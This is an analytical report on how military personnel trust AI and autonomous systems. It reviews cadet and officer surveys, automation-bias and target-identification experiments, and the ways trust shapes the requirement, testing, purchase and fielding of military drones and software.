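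The Australian cadets cared most about safety and accuracy. About 86% considered the risk of inaccurate targeting important, compared with 75.5% for losing human control and 59.4% for unclear accountability. Only 26.5% considered lower costs an important benefit. These results are not directly comparable with those of the American cadets, who were more tolerant of inaccuracy than their seniors. The Americans traded accuracy against success in particular scenarios, while the Australians rated each risk separately and could call all of them important.

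In later work on cadets at the academy, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2021) conclude that cadets are willing to work with autonomous systems under the right conditions. Galliott and Wyatt put less emphasis on this openness and present their results as a challenge to the assumption that junior leaders welcome autonomy. Both conclusions fit a group in which nearly everyone accepts a robot under human control and about half accept one that decides for itself how to use force.

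### Finnish staff officers

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, reports a survey of mid-career officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Officers at this level have typically served for ten to fifteen years. The 134 who replied, 69% of those invited, came from all branches of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard.

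Respondents rated their agreement with six statements, three of which were about AI. One of these was that advanced AI could manage limited military operations independently, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers replied that a human must make decisions affecting people's lives and remain responsible for lethal force. Some thought AI could give orders to other machines but not to people. Others saw little difference between an order from AI and one from a human when there was only one sensible thing to do.

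Officers also considered a statement about whether they could directly rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield. This measured only their intention to rely on it. Many said they could if the system had performed well in tests and they understood how it worked. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data, but still wanted a human to help interpret the result.

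Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' view as support for a "human on the loop", who supervises a system and can step in. But many replies seem closer to supporting a "human in the loop", who must approve each decision. Patriot's operator is on the loop in automatic mode and in the loop in semi-automatic mode. An officer who accepts AI with human involvement may therefore still object to the automatic mode.

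The third statement was that the armed forces should use AI only for routine data collection and monitoring. Turunen and Keinonen found that the answers to it changed significantly in autumn 2025. Most officers now wanted to use AI as widely as possible, because they thought limits would give the enemy an advantage. The researchers found that keeping up with Russia was one of the main reasons officers gave for accepting military AI.

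The researchers report no statistical test of this change, and they compared different groups of students. If 67 officers had answered in each year and about half of all officers held a given view, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. But the officers' written explanations also changed, which makes a real shift in opinion more likely. Better AI, the war in Ukraine and more experience with chatbots could all have contributed.

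### Comparing the surveys

| Who answered | Country and date of survey | What they judged | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers, mostly major to colonel | United States, October 2023 | Trust in an Army technology with nine varying features | Average around .65 out of 1, with limited variation by rank | Lushenko |
| Senior officers at the same colleges | United States, October 2023 | Trust in AI by level of decision and type of oversight | Lowest trust for strategic AI under machine oversight | Lushenko |
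| University cadets | United States, November 2023 | Trust in systems with the same nine features | More trust than senior officers, and more tolerance of inaccuracy | Modern War Institute |
| Academy cadets | Australia, 2019 | Willingness to deploy with lethal robots | 94% willing under full human control, 52% when the robot decides how to use force | Galliott and Wyatt |
| Staff course officers | Finland, 2023 and 2025 | Agreement with statements about AI | Support for wide use with a human involved, and fewer limits wanted in 2025 | Turunen and Keinonen |
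| Serving personnel | Britain, published 2025 | Ethical principles for human augmentation | No measure of trust in AI | Miron and colleagues |

The effect of rank seems to reverse depending on which surveys we compare. The American cadets trusted AI more than the American senior officers did, but the Australian cadets appear to trust it less than those same officers. Nearly half of the Australians would not deploy with the most independent robot, while the Americans gave fully autonomous systems an average rating above the midpoint.

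Wording could explain much of this. The Australian cadets were asked about going into combat with a potentially lethal robot that set its own tasks. Many of the fully autonomous systems in the American experiment only collected intelligence or relayed messages. An officer might trust a machine to relay messages but refuse to fight beside one that chooses its own human targets.

The Australian cadets also answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had used a capable AI system. The Finnish results suggest that opinions at the same career stage can change within two years, so rank need not explain a gap between answers given in 2019 and 2023. Country matters too, because Finland has a long border with Russia and its officers may accept risks that Australians would not. Turunen and Keinonen warn that their results are not directly comparable with the American and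 Australian ones because the questions, military education and culture differed.

These problems make the differences hard to explain, but they make the similarities more convincing. People of different ages and ranks in three countries, answering different questions, all became more reluctant when a machine could use force without human control. A quirk of one questionnaire could not easily produce that pattern. However, the pattern may partly reflect what the armed forces teach. An officer who has learned that humans must remain responsible for lethal force will probably say so in a survey, even if they would behave differently under fire.

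### Generation or rank

People often attribute higher trust among junior personnel to their being digital natives. In the podcast, Lushenko said younger people are much more fluent with gaming and social media. The gap between American cadets and senior officers fits this explanation, as does the survey of 18,000 adults in which younger generations trusted AI more.

Other evidence fits the generational explanation less well. Nearly half of the Australian cadets, who had also grown up with computers, rejected the most independent robot. Lushenko's own 2026 article cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007, which would include most of the cadets he surveyed, are sceptical of AI. And the Finnish officers' views seem to have changed far too quickly for one generation to have replaced another.

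Sparrow argued in the podcast that people who grow up with a technology may learn that the old fears about it were silly, but may also stop noticing problems that their elders were right to worry about. If cadets trust AI more, that does not mean their trust is better calibrated or that commanders should defer to them.

Senior officers may trust AI less because they can spot more of its mistakes. Lushenko described a war college exercise in which one group planned without AI, another used it to check for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. The class concluded afterwards that people need experience and expertise to recognise bad output. He gave no measurements of how well the groups did, so the exercise is little evidence that this explains senior officers' caution.

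Repeating both surveys in 2043 would help to separate these explanations, because the cadets of 2023 will then be about 40 and some will be lieutenant colonels. If the gap had largely disappeared by then, its likely cause would be growing up with computers; if not, age, experience or rank would be more likely.

Researchers could test the effect of rank sooner by comparing majors whom a promotion board narrowly selected for lieutenant colonel with those it narrowly passed over. The two groups would have similar ages, careers and education. If the promoted officers trusted AI less a year or two later, their new responsibilities would be a likely cause, though disappointment might also have affected those passed over.

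### Sergeants and enlisted soldiers

All the surveys of trust in AI in the table sampled officers or officers in training, but enlisted soldiers do most of the hands-on work with military equipment. Cadets are a poor substitute for them because, even at the same age as a private, a cadet is studying for a degree and preparing to give orders. Some groups are unusual even among officers in training. Michael Horowitz, who helped run a behavioural experiment with West Point cadets, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

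Galliott and Wyatt thought soldiers would be unlikely to trust a robot if their lieutenant was unwilling to deploy with it, and might leave it behind regardless of official guidance. But experienced sergeants also advise young officers in combat and shape how a unit uses its equipment, so Galliott and Wyatt called for a follow-up survey of sergeants and long-serving enlisted soldiers. The US Army trials with 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, could provide some of this evidence once the researchers publish the trust scores, especially if they report privates and sergeants separately.

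## Experience and training: what target-identification experiments show

Officers and cadets who say in surveys that they would be careful with AI may still defer to it when it contradicts them. Two experiments tested this by asking people to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, giving them a second opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, and then letting them change their answer. In the first experiment, people with some background in AI changed their answers more often than people with none. In the second, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians. The researchers think training may explain the difference, but their comparison can't show that it does.

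### Friend or enemy

The first experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), was a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each whether they were right.

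Respondents then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures. The first five were easier, while in the last five an important feature could be completely hidden. After respondents gave a first answer, an adviser offered an opinion, and they could switch or keep their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through them. A computer randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and their first answer stood.

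The advice was therefore right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Respondents didn't know this and had little chance to learn it, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds, before the adviser appeared. Many were also close to guessing. They identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when chance would have given 50%.

### A little knowledge of AI

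Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions made up one fifth of the score, how much the person had heard, read or studied about AI made up two fifths, and programming experience and the use of products that contain AI made up the rest. They expected people with no background to distrust the AI adviser, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners become confident before they know enough to notice their own mistakes.

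The table gives their model's estimates of how often people switched after advice from the AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (the quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is better supported than the fall, because few respondents had high scores. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The model for the combined score includes these terms:

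log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

Here x is the score, and the constant stands for everything else in the model, such as age and the difficulty of the round. The curve peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. If the chance of switching is 20% at a score of 0, it falls to 16% only at a perfect score of 1, but no respondent scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The data therefore suggest that switching rises with a little knowledge and then returns to roughly where it started. They don't show that experts switch less than novices.

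Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so more switching does not necessarily mean more mistakes. A little knowledge is worse than none only if the extra switching did harm, and for a typical respondent it did very little. Someone who is right 53% of the time loses almost no accuracy by deferring to an adviser who is right 50% of the time, though a skilled identifier would lose much more.

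Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence about judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than spoiled a right answer rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing about AI wouldn't obviously help anyone recognise a tail, so people with more background may simply have been better educated or paid more attention.

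### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets for *What is Human in Judgment*. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for minimal course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

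The measure of automation bias used only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft could reveal the right answer.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted model | 18.2% | 8.3% |

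The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. About half of the civilians' 1,592 rounds, or 796, would have had wrong advice, and their 143 errors are 18% of those. The cadets' 20 errors in about 258 such rounds are 8%. The model also adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this hardly changes the rates.

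In the model, being a cadet has a coefficient of −0.937. This is a difference in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of avoiding it. To turn the coefficient into a percentage:

1. Raising e to the power −0.937 gives an odds ratio of about 0.39, so a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were 39% of a similar civilian's.
2. The civilians' rate of 18.2% corresponds to odds of 0.182 ÷ 0.818, or about 0.222.
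3. Multiplying 0.222 by 0.39 gives odds of about 0.087 for cadets.
4. Dividing 0.087 by 1.087 turns these odds back into a probability of about 8%.

The small difference from the published 8.3% probably arises because the researchers averaged over people with different characteristics.

The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. If the civilian rate is 18.2%, the cadets' true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

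The gap may also understate how differently the two groups treated the AI. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably right more often, since they identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets would have given way to wrong advice in about 10% of the cases where their first answer was right, compared with about 35% for the civilians.

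### What counted as rejecting right advice

The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals seem too large for that. The 702 civilians completed 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 1,580 easier rounds should have included it, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The researchers counted 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, and the researchers counted 516.

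So the totals appear to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly said "friendly", heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Someone who accepted every useful correction from the AI would still score badly on this measure. Suppose a person initially identifies 80 of 100 aircraft correctly, and the AI correctly identifies a random 50 of them. In about 40 of those 50 cases, the person already has the right answer and has no reason to switch, but all 40 would count as algorithm aversion.

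Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the similar percentages don't show that cadets failed to use good advice as often as civilians did. Cadets may have used it better, since they probably had fewer mistakes to correct. To find out, the researchers would have to report how often each group switched when its first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

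### Calibration or stubbornness

Cadets who were right 77% of the time on their own would have done best in this experiment by ignoring the AI, which was right half the time. With a good adviser, rarely giving way would lead to more mistakes than following the advice. Suppose the AI identifies 90 aircraft in 100 correctly, a cadet identifies 77, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 28 aircraft, and the AI will be right on about 21 of those. A cadet who gives way in one disagreement out of ten will get about 78 right, compared with 90 for a cadet who always follows the AI.

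Kahn and colleagues have a better argument for good calibration, which is that cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The young civilians switched about as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates come from the text of the article. Its tables give switching rates about twice as high for both groups, without explaining the difference.)

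The cadets' response to the description was sensible, because testing usually indicates quality in real life. In the experiment, however, advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. The cadets' trust was therefore not calibrated, because it matched what they had been told about the adviser rather than how it performed.

Civilians can respond to such descriptions too. In the full sample of 9,000, people switched significantly more often when the adviser was well tested, although the difference was under two percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn found that the description of the AI mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. Defense One reported that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, whereas the survey described the adviser's past testing but gave no confidence level for a particular aircraft.

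### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at using it. West Point teaches all cadets the basics of AI, and its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full civilian sample. The researchers say they can't prove that training was the cause. Defense One nevertheless reported in its headline that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better.

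Knowledge of AI does not appear to explain the cadets' results, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice and the gap remained after adjusting for it. The curve from the first experiment is inconclusive. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets beyond its peak, but the cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks. The raw data peak earlier, and the two studies weighted the score differently.

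Several other differences could explain the gap:

- **Ability and effort.** The cadets did far better in practice, before any AI was involved. The civilians' 52% suggests that many of them found the task too hard or didn't try. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly.
- **Selection.** West Point chooses its students, who may have been careful or sure of themselves before they arrived.
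- **Country.** The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in their own analysis, but the model comparing cadets with civilians does not.
- **Date.** The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after more than two years in which students everywhere had seen ChatGPT make things up.

In reply to the last point, Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person has learned little about AI since 2022. But the experiment was about how people respond to advice from an AI, and that could easily have changed even though the task stayed the same. Their claim about the average person is least convincing for university students, who are among the people most likely to have used chatbots.

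A fair test would assign people to training at random. Orchinik and Rand (2026) did this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which 3,208 American civilians talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some first saw a short warning that such systems can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively. Their views moved about half as much as those of people who saw no warning, and the warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Resisting a political argument is a different skill from checking a target, but West Point could use the same design by giving half of a year's cadets a course on the errors of target-recognition software, testing everyone, and then teaching the other half.

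No target-identification experiment on military users appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The content of training would matter as well as the amount, since the US Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the system.

### Decisions to shoot

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but Australian researchers had tested cadets in August and September 2024. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition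 software produces, some of which were wrong.

The labels did not significantly affect whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. With only 81 cadets, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit, as it appears to be, its estimates for the sharper cabin clips imply that cadets were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when he had a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of the shots at the man with the camera, but did not. This looks more like algorithm aversion than sound independent judgement, although a cadet who expects an attack may have other reasons to fire at someone walking towards the patrol.

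Experienced personnel may also resist AI advice when lives are at stake. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system that helps to choose targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

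Here "aversion" means preferring a human source, which is not quite the same as rejecting a machine that is right. The preference was sensible if the human officers were more reliable, and providing more detail to remove it is an improvement only if the system's targets are good.

Civilians deferred to a machine much more often in a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They then showed one image again without its symbol and asked which symbol it had carried. A robot disagreed at random, and participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of those cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for 650 milliseconds, whereas the Australian cadets could keep watching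 the stranger. An operator's ability to check the target may matter more than whether they are a soldier or a civilian.

All these tests also involve active decisions about a target shown to the operator. The aircraft task took a median of 12 minutes and could not measure errors of omission. A cadet who resists wrong advice in such a short task might still not notice, at the end of a night watch, that a system has failed without warning.

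### Years, combat, hours and technical knowledge

The aircraft experiments cannot show how years of service affect trust, because the only military participants were cadets. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers. The pilots' mistakes in the 1992 engine-fire experiment suggest that a long career is not enough to prevent such errors. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* reports that, in that experiment or a very similar one, crews given wrong automated cues also talked less before acting than crews with a paper checklist. If long-serving crews check less because they talk less, training them as a team might help more than teaching each member about AI.

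The effect of combat experience on trust is almost untested. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the full report on the Australian experiment, records that only four of the 81 cadets had been in combat, too few to compare with the rest. Among American strike controllers, service in Iraq or Afghanistan was not significantly linked to preferring aircraft with a pilot on board, but that finding reflects stated preferences rather than observed behaviour.

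There is more evidence on time spent with a particular system, and here too use and stated trust did not always change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups reported similar trust throughout. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, which reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that trust fell as people grew tired or used the aid for longer, while their use of it stayed reasonably well calibrated. F-16 pilots, by contrast, came to trust their collision-avoidance system more as they learned that it had saved lives.

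*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the military experiment with the longest exposure, at three months. The study randomly assigned 62 US cadets to work with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. Afterwards the cadets faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Thirty cadets (about 48%) changed their answer when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

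Those cadets were easily swayed, but the experiment can't show that three months of working together was the reason. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that had just met the adviser, and none that answered the question again without advice. The choice also had no correct answer, so changing it was neither automation bias nor good use of advice.

General knowledge of AI was associated with more switching, up to a point, in the first experiment and did not predict errors in the second. The signals collector who used software to find signals but not to identify them had a different kind of knowledge. They knew that particular system's strengths and faults, and so knew which outputs to doubt. Respondents in the two aircraft experiments could not acquire this knowledge because they learned nothing about where the adviser tended to go wrong.

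## How differences in trust affect what is bought, fielded and used

Operators are usually the last to have a say in a system. Before a soldier switches on a new drone, officials have decided that the force needs one, testers have tried it, and a service has found the money to buy it. Any of them can block the drone, although they know different things about it and have different reasons for refusing.

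| Step | Whose trust counts | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Senior officers and officials who decide what the force needs | Leave the system out of their plans |
| Testing | Testers and safety officials | Withhold clearance |
| Purchase | Acquisition officials, legislators and the supplier | Choose a rival, withhold money or turn down the contract |
| Fielding | Commanders of ships and units | Delay installing it or leave it at base |
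| Daily use | Operators and the people who act on the output | Do the task by hand or ignore the output |

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, follows drones through these steps, which overlap because testing often continues after the first contract. He is a former Army aviation officer who wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities. He describes eight kinds of barrier to the spread of military AI and concludes that trust "will ultimately dictate the scale" of its use. Much of his evidence, however, concerns problems that trust cannot change, such as American factories being unable to build enough drones and many of the parts coming from China.

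### Requirements and testing

The US Army had good early evidence for its plan to pair Apache attack helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade flew Apaches alongside a mix of armed and unarmed drones. Its commander, a colonel, said that up to 95% of missions succeeded when the aircraft were paired, compared with 80% when they operated alone.

When the Army began a longer-term pairing in 2014, it chose the Shadow, a surveillance drone that it already knew and that the manufacturer had designed to work with the Apache. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. The results from Iraq were therefore weak evidence that this pairing would work.

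Senior officers may also reject a kind of machine for reasons that have little to do with trust. In 2016 the general who ran the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would start to take resources away from crewed aircraft, an objection he might have made even if drones never failed.

US law requires the Pentagon to test weapons "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether they are effective and suitable for "typical military users". The testing protects people who have little chance to refuse the equipment. During the Vietnam War, for instance, the United States rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and marines had to fight with a weapon that often failed.

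Testing can also take longer than a system's working life. Northrop Grumman won the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later. It was not cleared for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024. A series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, so the testers had reason to be careful and may even have missed something.

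In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could receive new tools that "fail when it matters most". Troops may be slow to adjust their trust, since a soldier who trusts a drone because the Army has tested and issued it probably won't know that the tests have changed.

Ukraine has handed much of this work to its front-line troops. Testing and approving an unmanned system there used to take one to two years, and can now take as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of fielding technology that fails, he replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This makes sense for a cheap drone, because usually only the drone is lost when it fails. It would be a poor way to find faults in an air-defence system, because the first sign of a fault might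 be that the system shoots down a friendly aircraft.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, Daniels (2026) worries about tests that are too easy. Daniels expects most future American operations to take place with poor communications or none, because an enemy will jam signals and attack networks and satellites. A system that performs well with a good connection may then behave in ways its users have never seen. Daniels wants testers to try AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, and companies to respond faster to user feedback.

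Daniels argues that the technology is developing faster than the testing, training and rules about authority that troops need in order to trust it. This is plausible and fits the cuts to the testing office. The Atlantic Council received support for the report from four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos and the AI firm Primer AI, which stand to gain if the armed forces adopt more AI. The council says Daniels had full control of the conclusions.

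### Purchases and the officers who approve them

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. A committee of the military services had chosen them, and Steckler suggests that some of the officers who decided what to buy may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so.

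Nothing in the account shows that the committee trusted the Switchblade more than its rivals, though this is possible. The services made the Replicator team work through existing contracts, which could explain the choice just as well. Two officials who had worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy for its poor results.

Legislators can make a service keep a system it no longer wants. The US Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that could better withstand jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly refused because they were dissatisfied with the plans to replace it. Members of both parties also lobbied for years to keep buying the Littoral Combat Ship, which had a long history of technical problems, because thousands of jobs depended on it.

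Suppliers can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These disputes were largely about how the buyer would use the technology, although AI companies have also expressed doubts about its reliability in high-stakes decisions.

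Officers may support buying a system without trusting it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) called this a serious problem when it published Lushenko's survey of officers at two American war colleges. The officers rated their trust in a type of AI-enabled warfare and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

Support for singleton warfare, in which AI makes strategic decisions under machine oversight, was 18.3% lower than in the comparison group, almost as large a drop as in trust. But officers supported minotaur warfare, in which machines direct troops on the battlefield, significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expected it to help American forces find and attack targets faster than the enemy could, and that they may have felt obliged to accept a form of warfare they would not have chosen.

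The survey does not show how many officers supported something they distrusted. If support averaged 3.5 and trust 3.1, there would be a gap even though average trust was above the midpoint. Counting the officers who gave a 4 or 5 for support and a 1 or 2 for trust would be more informative. The officers were also rating descriptions, and none had to sign a contract or put a unit under a machine's direction.

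An officer can also have a good reason to support a system before trusting it. Funding a prototype pays for the tests that show whether it deserves trust, and an officer who waited for complete trust would never fund anything new. Supporting a system without trusting it becomes dangerous when the person who approves it will never have to depend on it and those who will cannot refuse. For example, a colonel who supports minotaur warfare is unlikely to walk a patrol route that a machine has chosen, but a lieutenant might have to walk one.

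The gap also matters to people who rely on somebody else's approval. The senior British officials in the Alan Turing Institute's exercise wanted a formal scheme for approving AI models. They would naturally take approval to mean that a competent person trusted the system. If it only meant that someone thought Britain could not do without the system, the scheme would mislead the officials.

### What users ask for

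The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* describes interviews with 47 active-duty military students about what would lead them to accept and adopt an autonomous system. The researchers asked mostly open questions, then coded the transcripts. Transparency about the system mattered most, and the other two main factors were how useful it seemed and how easy it seemed to use. Lisa Matsuyama, the lead author, said that people want to know what a system can do and why they need it, and that this information can change how useful and easy to use it seems.

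The researchers found no significant differences between the branches of the armed forces. Matsuyama took this to mean that people in every branch agreed on what mattered, but 47 people are too few to support that conclusion. If they had been split equally between two branches, and half of those in one branch had named transparency, roughly 87% of those in the other would have had to name it for the study to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference. With more branches, each group would have been smaller and differences harder to detect.

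The result also differs from the survey of F-16 pilots, in which usefulness was most strongly linked to use of the collision-avoidance system. Both findings could be correct, because the pilots were judging a system they flew with, while the students were talking about autonomous systems in general and may have wanted to know more before deciding whether one would be useful. The students also described what would persuade them, and people can be wrong about that. The Huntsville team planned a questionnaire next, but a better test would be to give some units a full explanation of a new system and others only the standard manual, and see which used it more.

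*Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021), a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, began with informal interviews of serving troops and veterans who had used equipment that could injure them if it failed. The interviewees said that hands-on experience was critical, and that a system's reputation within the team mattered just as much. They liked simple equipment with only the features they needed, and turned down new systems in favour of older ones they trusted. Several had been badly hurt when technology failed, and Anderson and Mun acknowledge that this could have biased the interviewees' answers.

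Experience with dangerous equipment is expensive and risky to gain, and the armed forces often fail to record it. If a unit goes home after spending six months learning when a robot gets stuck, the next unit may have to learn it again. Anderson and Mun therefore propose a trust score, based on the predicted probability of failure, as a substitute for the experience new users lack. To test its effect, they designed an experiment with six conditions, in which people would assess systems with a low, medium or high level of control, with or without a trust score.

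The proposal treats the link between a score and adoption as a hypothesis. The West Point experiment gives it some support, because cadets deferred more often to an adviser that the survey described as well tested. But that description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so a score could persuade soldiers to use a bad system as easily as a good one.

Even an accurate score needs careful explanation. If a mine-detecting robot works on 95% of searches, a squad that depends on it for 20 searches has only about a 36% chance of completing them all without a failure (0.95 to the power of 20). If the robot works only 70% of the time in mud, the chance of completing 20 searches there without a failure is below one in a thousand. Soldiers who prefer an old metal detector to a new robot that scores 95% may have understood this risk better than the person who bought the robot.

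### When units leave equipment behind

Jim Lollar, who had operated the Shadow drone, told Steckler that infantry units considered it a "valued asset", while aviation units thought it "just a liability". The infantry used it to watch the ground, which it did well enough. Apache crews needed a drone that could launch quickly and keep up with them in bad weather, and they were too busy in the cockpit to deal with the Shadow's faults. Both groups may have judged it correctly for their own work.

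Some aviation units eventually left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. One company commander said they had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft available. The users' judgement decided whether these units took the system to war, but it had little effect on what the Army bought. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

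Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report problems. His view carries some weight because the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with drones. The Army was still publishing papers that praised the programme in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. Steckler recommends anonymous channels through which troops of any rank could report a failing system.

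Jai Galliott, one of the researchers who surveyed Australian cadets, argues that trust depends on leadership as well as engineering, because soldiers take their lead from their lieutenant. The case of the Shadow drone supports part of this view. A better drone would have removed many of the complaints, but engineers could not have changed which units received it or whether commanders felt able to criticise it.

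A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler thinks a lack of doctrine and training had undermined trust. This is close to direct evidence that distrust led a commander to delay adopting a system, but it comes second-hand from one anonymous official. A sensible captain might also delay any major software update while the ship was under missile attack, whether or not the update used AI.

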